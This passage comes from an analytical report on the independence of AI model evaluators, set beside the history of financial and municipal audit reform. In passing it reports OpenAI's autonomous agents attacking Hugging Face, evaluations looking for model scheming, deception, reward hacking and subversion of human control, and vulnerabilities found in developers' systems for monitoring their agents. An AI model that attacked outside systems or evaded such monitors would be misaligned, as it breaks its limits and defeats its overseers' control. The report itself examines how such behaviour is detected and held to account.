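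India's national government followed in August 2025 with its Environment Audit Rules. The rules (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025) require auditors to be randomly assigned to projects, but leave the size and payment of audit fees to later guidelines. One rule also conflicts with random assignment by listing audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" (the company under audit) among an auditor's duties. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a legal commentary from Law and Other Things, warns that gaps in authority and transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility. If companies can still choose their auditors in some cases, much of what the Gujarat reform achieved could be lost.

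India also uses outside appointment for the financial audits of state-owned companies. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Mandate of the Comptroller and Auditor General* explains that this official appoints the auditors and can then carry out a supplementary audit of the yearly accounts and further test audits during the year. Like the repeat measurements in Gujarat, these extra audits give the auditors reason to expect that someone will check their work.

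### Drawing lots for Italian town auditors

Italy changed how towns get their auditors but left the rules on pay alone, so it is a better test of assignment alone. Until 2012, mayors in effect chose the accountants who checked their town's budget. The government then began drawing auditors at random from a public list, starting in each town when the current auditor's three-year term ended. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, compared towns that switched early with those that switched later. Mayors could not choose when to switch, because the date depended on when their town had appointed its auditor years before.

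The old system had produced some close relationships between auditors and towns. Before the reform, 31% of auditors lived in the town they audited and 57% were reappointed for a second term. Afterwards both figures were about 1%. Towns with a randomly drawn auditor spent 9% more on repaying debt and improved their budget surplus by 8%. They did this mostly by collecting more property tax, apparently from owners who had been avoiding it, rather than by cutting spending.

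The improvement seems to have come partly from removing auditors' hope of reappointment. It was larger in towns whose last chosen auditor was in a first term, and could still be reappointed, than in towns whose last chosen auditor was in the final term. This fits the earlier finding that auditors of Italian listed companies became stricter in their last term. But the lottery also brought in thousands of new auditors, who accounted for much of the effect in small towns. Larger towns, which could be assigned only experienced auditors, also improved, so the new auditors don't explain the whole effect.

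The main limitation is that Vannutelli measured the towns' finances, not the accuracy of the audits. Town auditors in Italy also advise on the budget, so some may have improved it by giving better advice. The study also covers only the first few years of the new system, because Italy changed its accounting rules in 2016.

Italy had little trouble finding auditors. It has more than 150,000 registered accountants who can do the work. About 20% of those drawn first turned the job down, usually because the town was far away, but fewer than 3% of towns needed a new draw. Politics was a bigger problem, and in December 2019 large towns won back the right to choose the head of their audit committee.

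### Late audits in English councils

English councils have little power over their auditors, but many have gone without a proper audit. A public body, the Audit Commission, oversaw and delivered council audits until the government abolished it in 2015 and moved the work to private firms. Councils could choose their own auditor, but most opted into a scheme run by Public Sector Audit Appointments (PSAA), a company that began as an initiative of the Local Government Association (LGA), which represents councils.

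PSAA chooses and contracts with the audit firm. Its *2026/27 auditor appointments and audit fee scale* explains that PSAA also sets the fee, which the council must pay and the auditor collects on PSAA's behalf. Councils therefore fund their own audits, much as companies do, but an unhappy finance director can't dismiss the auditor or negotiate the fee.

The scheme has not produced audits on time. The National Audit Office's *Progress update timeliness of local auditor reporting* (2023) found that 35% of local bodies lacked an audit opinion on their 2020/21 accounts a year after the deadline. The government's *Addressing the local audit backlog in England* reports that only 1% of bodies published audited 2022/23 accounts by the original date. The backlog eventually reached almost 1,000 audits.

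The government responded by setting deadlines for councils to publish their accounts, whether or not the auditors had finished. This cleared much of the backlog, but often without an audit that anyone could rely on. An auditor who runs out of time "disclaims" the opinion, which means saying there is too little evidence to judge the accounts. *More local government bodies receive disclaimed audit opinions* (2026), from ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, reports that 188 bodies, or 41%, received a disclaimer for 2024/25 because of the deadline, and only 183 received a clean opinion.

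A disclaimer also makes later audits harder, because the next year's accounts start from balances that nobody has checked. So many English councils' figures lacked an audit that in June 2026 the head of the National Audit Office issued a disclaimer on the accounts of the whole British public sector for the third year running (PSAA's *August 2026 update* (2026)).

Too few firms wanted the work when PSAA bought audits for the years from 2023/24. It ended up with only one more firm than before, and two firms won 59% of the business by value. The National Audit Office expected fees to rise by about 150%, so a council paying £100,000 would pay £250,000. Fees had fallen after the private market replaced the Audit Commission, and an increase of that size suggests they had fallen too low to attract enough auditors. In Gujarat, by contrast, the researchers paid well above the usual price and had more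 volunteers than they needed.

The government also offered up to £49 million in grants for the extra costs of clearing the backlog, according to *Audit build-back grant 2024 to 2025*.

The experience of Scotland and Wales suggests that a public body can appoint auditors without delays like these if it has enough of them. Audit Reform Lab, a research group at the University of Sheffield, studied more than 300 English councils between 2018 and 2024 and found that their audits performed notably worse than those in Scotland and Wales, where public audit bodies kept control of the system. It blames the private market that replaced the Audit Commission in England. However, the three countries differ in other ways, and England has far more councils to audit.

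England is moving back towards a public system. A new Local Audit Office opened on 1 December 2026 and will take over appointing and overseeing council auditors in stages until April 2027 (Eichler, 2026, *New Local Audit Office launched to oversee council accounts*). The Sheffield researchers want the office to employ its own auditors so that councils don't depend entirely on private firms. For now it will probably have to work with much the same firms as before, because the contracts PSAA awarded in 2022 can cover audits up to 2029/30.

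## Who pays AI evaluators now, and on what terms?

An AI developer decides which outside organisations may test its unreleased models and negotiates the terms with each of them. No public body assigns evaluators to developers as PSAA assigns auditors to English councils. Among evaluators, METR refuses developers' fees, Apollo Research generally asks for them, and Epoch AI earns some alongside large grants.

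OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company offers to compensate every outside assessor, either by paying them directly or by covering the cost of using its models, and that some decline. No payment depends on the results, which avoids the problem rating agencies had when they were paid only if they issued the rating. But an assessor on a flat fee can still hope for more work, and so still has a reason to please the company.

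### How evaluators are funded

Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer's intentions. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and Epoch AI tracks trends in AI and builds benchmarks. Governments also run evaluators, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

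| Evaluator | Legal form | Fees from developers | Support in kind | Shareholdings | Other products and services |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit | Refuses them | Model access, free tokens | No shareholders | Technical help for the European AI Office |
| Transluce | Nonprofit | None for its OpenAI pilot | Computing power, devices, workspace | No shareholders | Docent, a tool for analysing AI agents |
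| Apollo Research | Public benefit corporation | Usually asks for market rates | Model access, computing power | Refuses investment from organisations it evaluates | Watcher, a tool for monitoring coding agents |
| Goodfire | Company with outside investors | Probably, for its OpenAI pilot | Model access | Anthropic invested in 2025 | Interpretability platform |
| Epoch AI | Nonprofit | Yes, from several developers | None listed | No shareholders, but it owns AI stocks | Consulting for companies and governments |
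| Government institutes | Parts of government | None | Model access | No shareholders | None |

METR relies on donations from foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences, and from the AI Security Institute. It was once open to donations from employees of the leading AI companies but now refuses them. This independence is expensive because METR has to raise money from donors to recruit researchers who could otherwise earn an AI company's salary.

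Epoch AI depends much more on one donor than on any developer. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists gifts worth about $50 million since 2022, including about $48 million from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Epoch has also worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, including on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that OpenAI funded. It aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants and spends any profit on public research. Before taking on a partner, it asks whether it will have full editorial independence.

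Epoch also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, reasoning that gains would give it more money when its work matters most. This hedge is sensible for a research group, but it is awkward when that group also evaluates AI models. Auditors may not own shares in their clients, yet if Epoch's portfolio includes Google's parent company, for example, Epoch owns part of a business whose models it has tested.

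Apollo Research was first funded by a mix of grants and contracts and has since moved towards commercial work. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to it of about $2.2 million. In its *18-month update* (2024), Apollo Research reported income from foundations, governments and AI companies, and said that its leaders still had to spend much of their time raising money. In January, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, because it thought a nonprofit would struggle to meet the growing demand for its work. It also set up a separate product team.

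Apollo Research sets out its rules on money in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It generally asks for a fair market price and rejects pay that depends on the outcome. It accepts no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and staff with a financial interest in a developer can't work on that developer's evaluation. OpenAI is probably paying for Apollo's current pilot, since OpenAI offers payment and Apollo usually asks for it.

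Charging a fair price does not make Apollo less dependent on a large client. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists 16 assessments of new models from August 2024 to July 2026, 12 of them for OpenAI. OpenAI may account for less than 75% of Apollo's income, but the EU's threshold for questioning an auditor's dependence on one client is 15% of the auditor's fees.

Goodfire has ties to two rival developers. Anthropic has invested in it, and Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable by staying independent. In the pilot, Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to make their models safer, although it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which would make Goodfire's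 role closer to a consultant's than an auditor's. The takeover interest is probably a bigger conflict than any fee, since Goodfire's owners could gain far more from a sale than from an evaluation contract.

Taxpayers fund the government institutes, so the institutes don't need developers' money. But they still rely largely on developers' cooperation to test models before release, and a government that wants its own AI industry to succeed is not entirely neutral. Governments also pay other evaluators. The European AI Office, for example, has bought technical advice from METR and Epoch.

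### The September pledges

In September 2026 several AI companies promised to let evaluators work inside them. Outside evaluators who test a finished model see only how it behaves in the tests, while embedded evaluators may also be able to examine how the developer trained the model, read the developer's monitoring records and talk to its researchers. Auditors work inside companies for similar reasons.

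The pledges followed news of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Anthropic said it would start an embedded evaluator programme, and on 12 September Altman promised that OpenAI would give embedded evaluators "employee-like access". The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, published six days later, cites similar calls for embedded evaluators by Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), company leaders presented embedding as the first step towards controlling the pace of AI development. Apollo welcomed the idea but warned that it might "not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if developers ignored their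 findings.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 22 September that OpenAI had published four areas for assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. One principle gives OpenAI time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

Delaying publication makes sense for a flaw that criminals could exploit, but less for a finding that is merely embarrassing. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* treats security vulnerabilities much as cybersecurity researchers do, by warning the developer first, and puts most problems with a model's behaviour in a separate category.

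When OpenAI announced its pilots in November, it presented them as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord. It did not mention Altman's pledge, and Mowshowitz took the omission as a sign that the company was backing away from it.

### Transluce's agreement with OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. Transluce had described its own terms three days earlier in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce's staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming a task's measure of success instead of doing the task).

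**Access.** Transluce can use a handful of OpenAI's models, including at least one unreleased model, and read their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works on a problem. It can also see selected tests, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

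Transluce and its staff accept no money from OpenAI for the pilot, but OpenAI supplies the computing power, devices and a temporary workspace. This support is narrower than the free tokens METR receives, which are not tied to a single evaluation. However, whoever supplies the computing power may also be able to limit how many tests an evaluator runs.

OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. Some screening is reasonable because these people will see valuable secrets. But a developer could also use this power to keep out a tough critic, as Enron did when it got Andersen to take Carl Bass off its work.

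**Publication.** Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees it in advance and can request the removal of intellectual property "and other non-public information". The latter category could cover a great deal, since the point of embedding evaluators is to learn things that aren't public. Transluce can tell readers if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

Transluce also can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If a released model deceived its testers in 2% of cases and an internal one did so in 10%, the public report could include only the 2% figure. This limitation is serious because an internal model may be more capable than any model on sale, and a developer may already be using it to write code or do research.

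**Disputes.** OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the foundation that oversees the company, will get Transluce's unredacted findings. Transluce takes disagreements to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the committee, but it can also go directly to the committee. Auditors have a similar right to bypass managers and go to the audit committee. This helps only if the committee is willing to challenge executives, which Enron's directors were not.

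These terms give evaluators more freedom than some earlier OpenAI contracts did. The sample clauses OpenAI published in November 2025 required assessors to get the company's written approval before publishing anything and made the agreement's terms confidential. Transluce can now describe its terms, so readers can at least judge how much weight to give its report.

The pilot is also a trial for a fuller assessment, which Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out in early 2027. That assessment would involve broader access, which they have not finalised. The pilot should end around mid-January, so Transluce may be writing its report while it negotiates the next assessment. Although it turned down the fee, it could still lose that later work if OpenAI dislikes the findings.

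### Apollo's and METR's pilots

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team will examine whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened during OpenAI's own use of the models, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal it. Apollo plans two public reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but cannot ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

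Under an extra restriction, Apollo can publish what it learns from OpenAI's employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo needs either OpenAI's confirmation or other evidence, such as the system's logs. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also gives the company some control over whether Apollo can publish unfavourable statements by its employees. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

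METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. In reinforcement learning, a developer trains a model by rewarding it for successful results. METR can choose its own priorities within the agreed access, and the two organisations have provisionally agreed on a further test of OpenAI's monitoring. METR refuses fees but still has to negotiate over disclosure. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and other non-public information, then decided which of that information METR could publish.

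Critics of the pilots have mostly complained about access, not money. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators have to inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee with doubts about safety might well keep quiet because of that rule.

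OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. A limited trial is a reasonable start, especially when outsiders will see valuable secrets, but Altman had promised much more, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Apollo has also been openly critical. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo considered OpenAI's terms too narrow for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training". It is encouraging that an evaluator with so much OpenAI work felt able to say this in public. But complaining about access is easier than publishing a damaging finding, and Apollo still took the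 job.

### What AEF-1 and the open letter require

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has tried to set minimum terms for AI evaluations. Its AEF-1 standard includes a checklist that evaluators can publish with their results. More than 100 people signed the forum's open letter on embedded evaluators, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and several people who run or work for evaluators.

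AEF-1, as quoted by Bak-Coleman, requires that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". The letter also says that AI companies should not own or govern embedded evaluators, and that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with them. The restriction on other business resembles the limits on what auditors can sell to the companies they audit. Apollo would probably violate it by selling a lot of Watcher subscriptions to a developer whose models it was also evaluating.

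The letter rules out rewards that depend on the findings and calls for protection from retaliatory lawsuits. It also calls for funding that would continue after an unflattering report, but does not specify who should provide it.

Under AEF-1, evaluators should disclose potential conflicts of interest, including shares that the developer or a competitor holds in them. The letter calls on them to publish their methods, findings and terms. It would let developers remove only a few kinds of information, such as trade secrets and private data, and only for a limited time.

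OpenAI's agreement with Transluce meets some of these conditions. Transluce takes no payment, controls its report, can publish its terms and can speak to a board committee. But it does not have the same access as OpenAI's highly privileged employees, which the letter calls for. OpenAI can also request the removal of more kinds of information than the letter would allow, and Transluce mentions no date after which it could publish results about internal models. Jacob Steinhardt, Transluce's chief executive, signed the letter about two months before Transluce accepted these terms. This suggests that evaluators can't insist on their minimum conditions when the developer can choose another evaluator.

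### Bak-Coleman's criticisms

Joe Bak-Coleman argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) that even evaluators who met the forum's conditions would not be independent enough. He traces links between AI companies, wealthy investors, charities and the forum's members, and describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities support evaluators, and staff move between all three. He asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" funded the inspectors.

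People involved in the forum responded by pointing him to AEF-1. On 3 December he published a second post arguing that the standard has large gaps.

One gap in AEF-1's checklist is recent employment. The checklist includes a question about whether anyone working on an evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. An evaluator who left the developer last month, or who is waiting for a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. Conflict-of-interest questions at scientific journals usually cover a longer period, which at *PNAS* is the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman cites a researcher who left OpenAI for METR and is credited in METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. He also notes that one of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic while METR was assessing that company.

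This is probably his strongest point, and the problem would be easy to fix. Auditors already have to wait before taking certain senior jobs with a client, and OpenAI's own protocols for the pilots include cooling-off periods. But few people understand how developers train advanced models, and many of them learned it by working for one. A strict four-year rule could leave evaluators short of staff, while requiring them to disclose recent jobs and current job talks would add almost no burden.

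Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 bars control only by the developer under evaluation. OpenAI could control an evaluator that tests Anthropic's models, as long as the evaluator disclosed any shares OpenAI held. He cites Goodfire, which is assessing OpenAI after taking investment from Anthropic. He does not claim that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still has one. A competitor's stake also creates a different bias from an issuer's fee, because Anthropic would gain from harsh findings about OpenAI. Readers should know about such a stake, but it would not explain a lenient report.

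His complaint about future access is harder to address with a rule. Transluce's follow-up, planned for 2027, shows how easily an evaluator can have reason to worry about being invited back, even when nobody has done anything wrong.

Donors' interests are a more indirect concern. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt took part. Tallinn is the main funder behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Moskovitz is a main funder of Coefficient Giving, and Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences. Between them, these organisations have supported METR, Apollo and Epoch. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 allows such donors to hold stakes in AI companies and does not require evaluators to disclose those stakes.

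Bak-Coleman expects people to reply that some of these donors have moved their AI shares into charitable vehicles. That removes most of the personal profit, though the charity still has more to give away if the shares rise, and some of that money may go to evaluators. But many of these donors give because they worry about AI, and an evaluator that flattered developers would be of little use to them. Unlike a developer, a donor also doesn't choose who evaluates a particular model. Donors' shares are therefore probably a weaker source of bias than the fees or access a developer provides. They still matter for independence in appearance, and under its own conflict-of-interest policy, METR asks whether a reasonable outsider would trust an assessment materially less after learning the details.

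## Is there evidence that developers' money or access has bent AI evaluations?

No public case proves that an outside evaluator changed a finding to please an AI developer, but developers have influenced which results and evidence the public sees. The clearest example is a popular chatbot ranking that let developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only one. Evaluators have still published many findings that developers are unlikely to have wanted.

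Each case raises three separate questions: whether the evaluator had a tie to the developer, whether readers knew about it, and whether it changed a result. A test can be honest or biased whether or not its sponsor was disclosed.

### FrontierMath

In November 2024 Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems on which the best models scored under 2%. A month later OpenAI said that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of them. The public learned only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

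Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems and could read both the problems and the solutions. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November but got permission only shortly before OpenAI presented o3, and even then it did not explain who owned the problems or who could read them. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know that an AI company was paying, although the contract allowed Epoch to tell them that much.

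It is less clear whether the tie affected o3's score. A developer that has the solutions could train its model on them, or use the problems to decide what else to train it on. Epoch mentioned a "verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not train on the material, in a comment quoted in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. An OpenAI researcher denied that the company had used the material to develop o3. But outsiders could not check either statement, and OpenAI had run the test itself. Romer quotes Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, admitting that Epoch had not yet verified the 25% figure.

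When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored only about 10%. OpenAI didn't necessarily cheat, since the released model differed from the one it had tested in December, and Epoch noted that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a different selection of problems. Still, the result shows that a developer's own score on a benchmark it owns can be a poor guide to the product outsiders will get.

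Epoch's main technical safeguard was a holdout set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. A model that had memorised the other solutions should do noticeably worse on these. The check is coarse, because a model that can really solve 25% of such problems would usually score between about 13% and 37% on a set of 50. It could therefore expose large-scale memorisation but not a modest advantage. OpenAI would also see the holdout problems, so it could in principle pay mathematicians to solve them.

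Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding before they took part, and to disclose its sponsors and their access to data. It still works for companies whose models it tests, but it now lists these engagements publicly. They include a 2026 audit of FrontierMath's data for OpenAI and a test of Google DeepMind's "AI co-mathematician" on the benchmark.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

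Chatbot Arena is a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Its operator, LMArena, uses the votes to score and rank the models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) examined about two million of these contests, covering 243 models, and found that a few large developers could privately test many versions of a model and then choose which one to put on the public ranking. Meta tested 27 versions privately before it released Llama 4.

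This is ratings shopping, with voters in place of rating agencies. If the 27 versions are equally good and luck gives each score a standard deviation of about 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues showed that luck matters on the real site by submitting two identical copies of one model, which scored 17 points apart, with other models ranked between them.

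Large developers also received more data from the site. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights received less than a third combined. In one experiment, adding Arena data to a model's training more than doubled its win rate on ArenaHard, a related automated test.

LMArena replied that any developer could test models privately, that it had announced the policy in March 2024, and that the tests helped developers learn which version people preferred. It also disputed several of the calculations and pointed out that ArenaHard uses an AI judge rather than human votes. LMArena is partly right. If a developer finds a version that people like better and releases it, the higher score is deserved, and new votes after the release should gradually correct for luck.

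In April 2025 Meta advertised second place on LMArena's ranking for an experimental Llama 4 model tuned for conversation, but it released a different version to the public. When LMArena added the released version, it came 32nd. LMArena said that Meta had not interpreted its policy the way LMArena expected, and tightened the rules.

Readers of the ranking could know that developers tested models privately, but not how many versions each developer had tried. Here the developers' privileges changed the published results, though nobody has shown that LMArena meant to favour anyone. Singh and several colleagues worked for Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the site, so they had an interest in the outcome too. Their test with identical copies is still persuasive because it is simple and others can repeat it.

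### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 is harder to judge. METR took no fee and reached some uncomfortable conclusions, but Anthropic controlled much of what METR could publish. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal data on training, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

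METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration.

This is not obviously bad news for Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, since investors may like to hear that its products are improving twice as fast. METR's findings about Anthropic's earlier statements were more awkward. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in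 the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). Five days after METR published its review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, but attributed this to its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress.

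Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but METR could disclose that this had happened and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR says that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said that publishing this material could help other developers move faster.

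That reason is plausible, since such details are valuable to competitors and could speed up a race that worries METR too. But readers have to take METR's word for its most important judgments. For example, METR reports that it saw no clear bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating, but readers can't see the evidence behind that judgment. As far as anyone can tell, the redactions removed evidence from the report but didn't change its conclusions.

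Anthropic had even more power over an earlier review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that the company could have vetoed their review. They say Anthropic redacted nothing, and that they made only minor changes after its comments and kept all their conclusions. But if Anthropic had blocked the review, the public would probably never have heard about it unless the contract allowed METR to announce a veto.

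Anthropic also withdrew one part of the later assessment midway, before METR had reached any conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. There was no finding to bias, but the withdrawal may have affected what the public knows more than any rewording could, since outsiders often ask whether developers spend enough on safety.

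The evaluator in Bak-Coleman's example, who was discussing a job with Anthropic, worked on this assessment. METR disclosed the talks. It said that the evaluator declined an offer and that a colleague without the conflict reviewed the evaluator's work.

The colleague's review was sensible but could not remove the problem completely, because a reviewer can check a calculation or a sentence but may not notice that someone avoided an awkward question in an interview. The team was so small that one person's choices could have affected the results. There is no sign that they did, and the published findings don't look like those of an evaluator trying to win favour.

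### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also need a developer's employees to speak frankly to them. In early October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) describes the open letter in which the researchers denied mishandling sensitive information.

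Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was his job and that he was given no more details. The letter said Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models open to monitoring, and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests.

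OpenAI gave a different account, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say publicly what they had shared or which policy they had broken.

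The two accounts are partly compatible. An employee whose job is to help an evaluator can still share something the company has good reason to protect. Without knowing what the researchers shared, outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI punished a real breach or used its confidentiality rules against people who were too helpful to the evaluator.

The dismissals cannot have changed METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, which had come out in late August, but they may affect later evaluations. The three researchers warned that former colleagues had become afraid to speak and work as they had before. An employee who saw the dismissals may answer an evaluator's questions more cautiously, even if OpenAI had good reasons for them. The evaluator would then receive less information and might write a more favourable report without anyone having asked for one.

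### Findings that developers did not want

Several of METR's reports have been quite harsh, whereas one would expect mild reports if developers had captured their evaluators. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

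METR also tests the systems that developers use to monitor their own AI agents. During a three-week exercise at Anthropic in March 2026, a METR staff member discovered several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, published similar findings about OpenAI, two weeks after the dispute over the dismissals became public. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that affected its working systems, but METR had not verified this.

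These reports are good evidence that developers do not dictate METR's findings, but weaker evidence against subtler pressure. In both its May and November reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR criticised the company's reasoning but agreed that the catastrophic risk was low. The risk may have been low. In May METR cited as reasons for agreeing its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research. But it is easier to tell a developer that its survey was badly designed than that its model is too dangerous to use. A better test of METR's independence will come when it has evidence that a model is too dangerous to use.

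Developers may also have little need to influence an evaluator they can ignore. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined 449 evaluations by governments, academics and other outside organisations since March 2023. Stephen Casper and three colleagues counted 1,120 findings and classified 211 as evidence of a possible safety hazard in a particular company's models. They found no specific and proportionate public response from the company to 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that met their test for significant risk. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211, but only one case led to binding action.

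The 86% figure probably overstates how often companies did nothing. A company counted as responding only if it announced a particular change, such as a new safeguard, and credited the finding that led to it, so one that quietly fixed the problem would count as unresponsive. Even so, outsiders could confirm a proper response to only 25 of the 179 findings. By contrast, a low credit rating could stop a bond sale, which gave issuers a strong reason to press for a better one. A developer has less reason to press for a better evaluation if it can release its model whatever the evaluator writes.

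### Findings that nobody sees

All of these cases came to light because somebody disclosed them, so they can't show how often developers influence evaluations. Suppose evaluators run 100 tests, 30 of which reveal a serious problem, and developers persuade them to withhold ten of those 30 results. The public sees 90 reports, 20 of them critical, just as it would if evaluators had run 90 tests, found 20 problems and published everything. The number of critical reports therefore can't show whether developers kept others from being published.

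Some results have stayed private. METR, for example, had no right to publish its early findings on GPT-4 and Claude. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations that developers cited in 75 system cards, the documents they publish about new models, and found that the developers had done 68% of them internally. The outside evaluators came from a small group that several developers used, and some of these evaluators received developer funding. But developers choose what to cite, so the study could not count the evaluations they left out.

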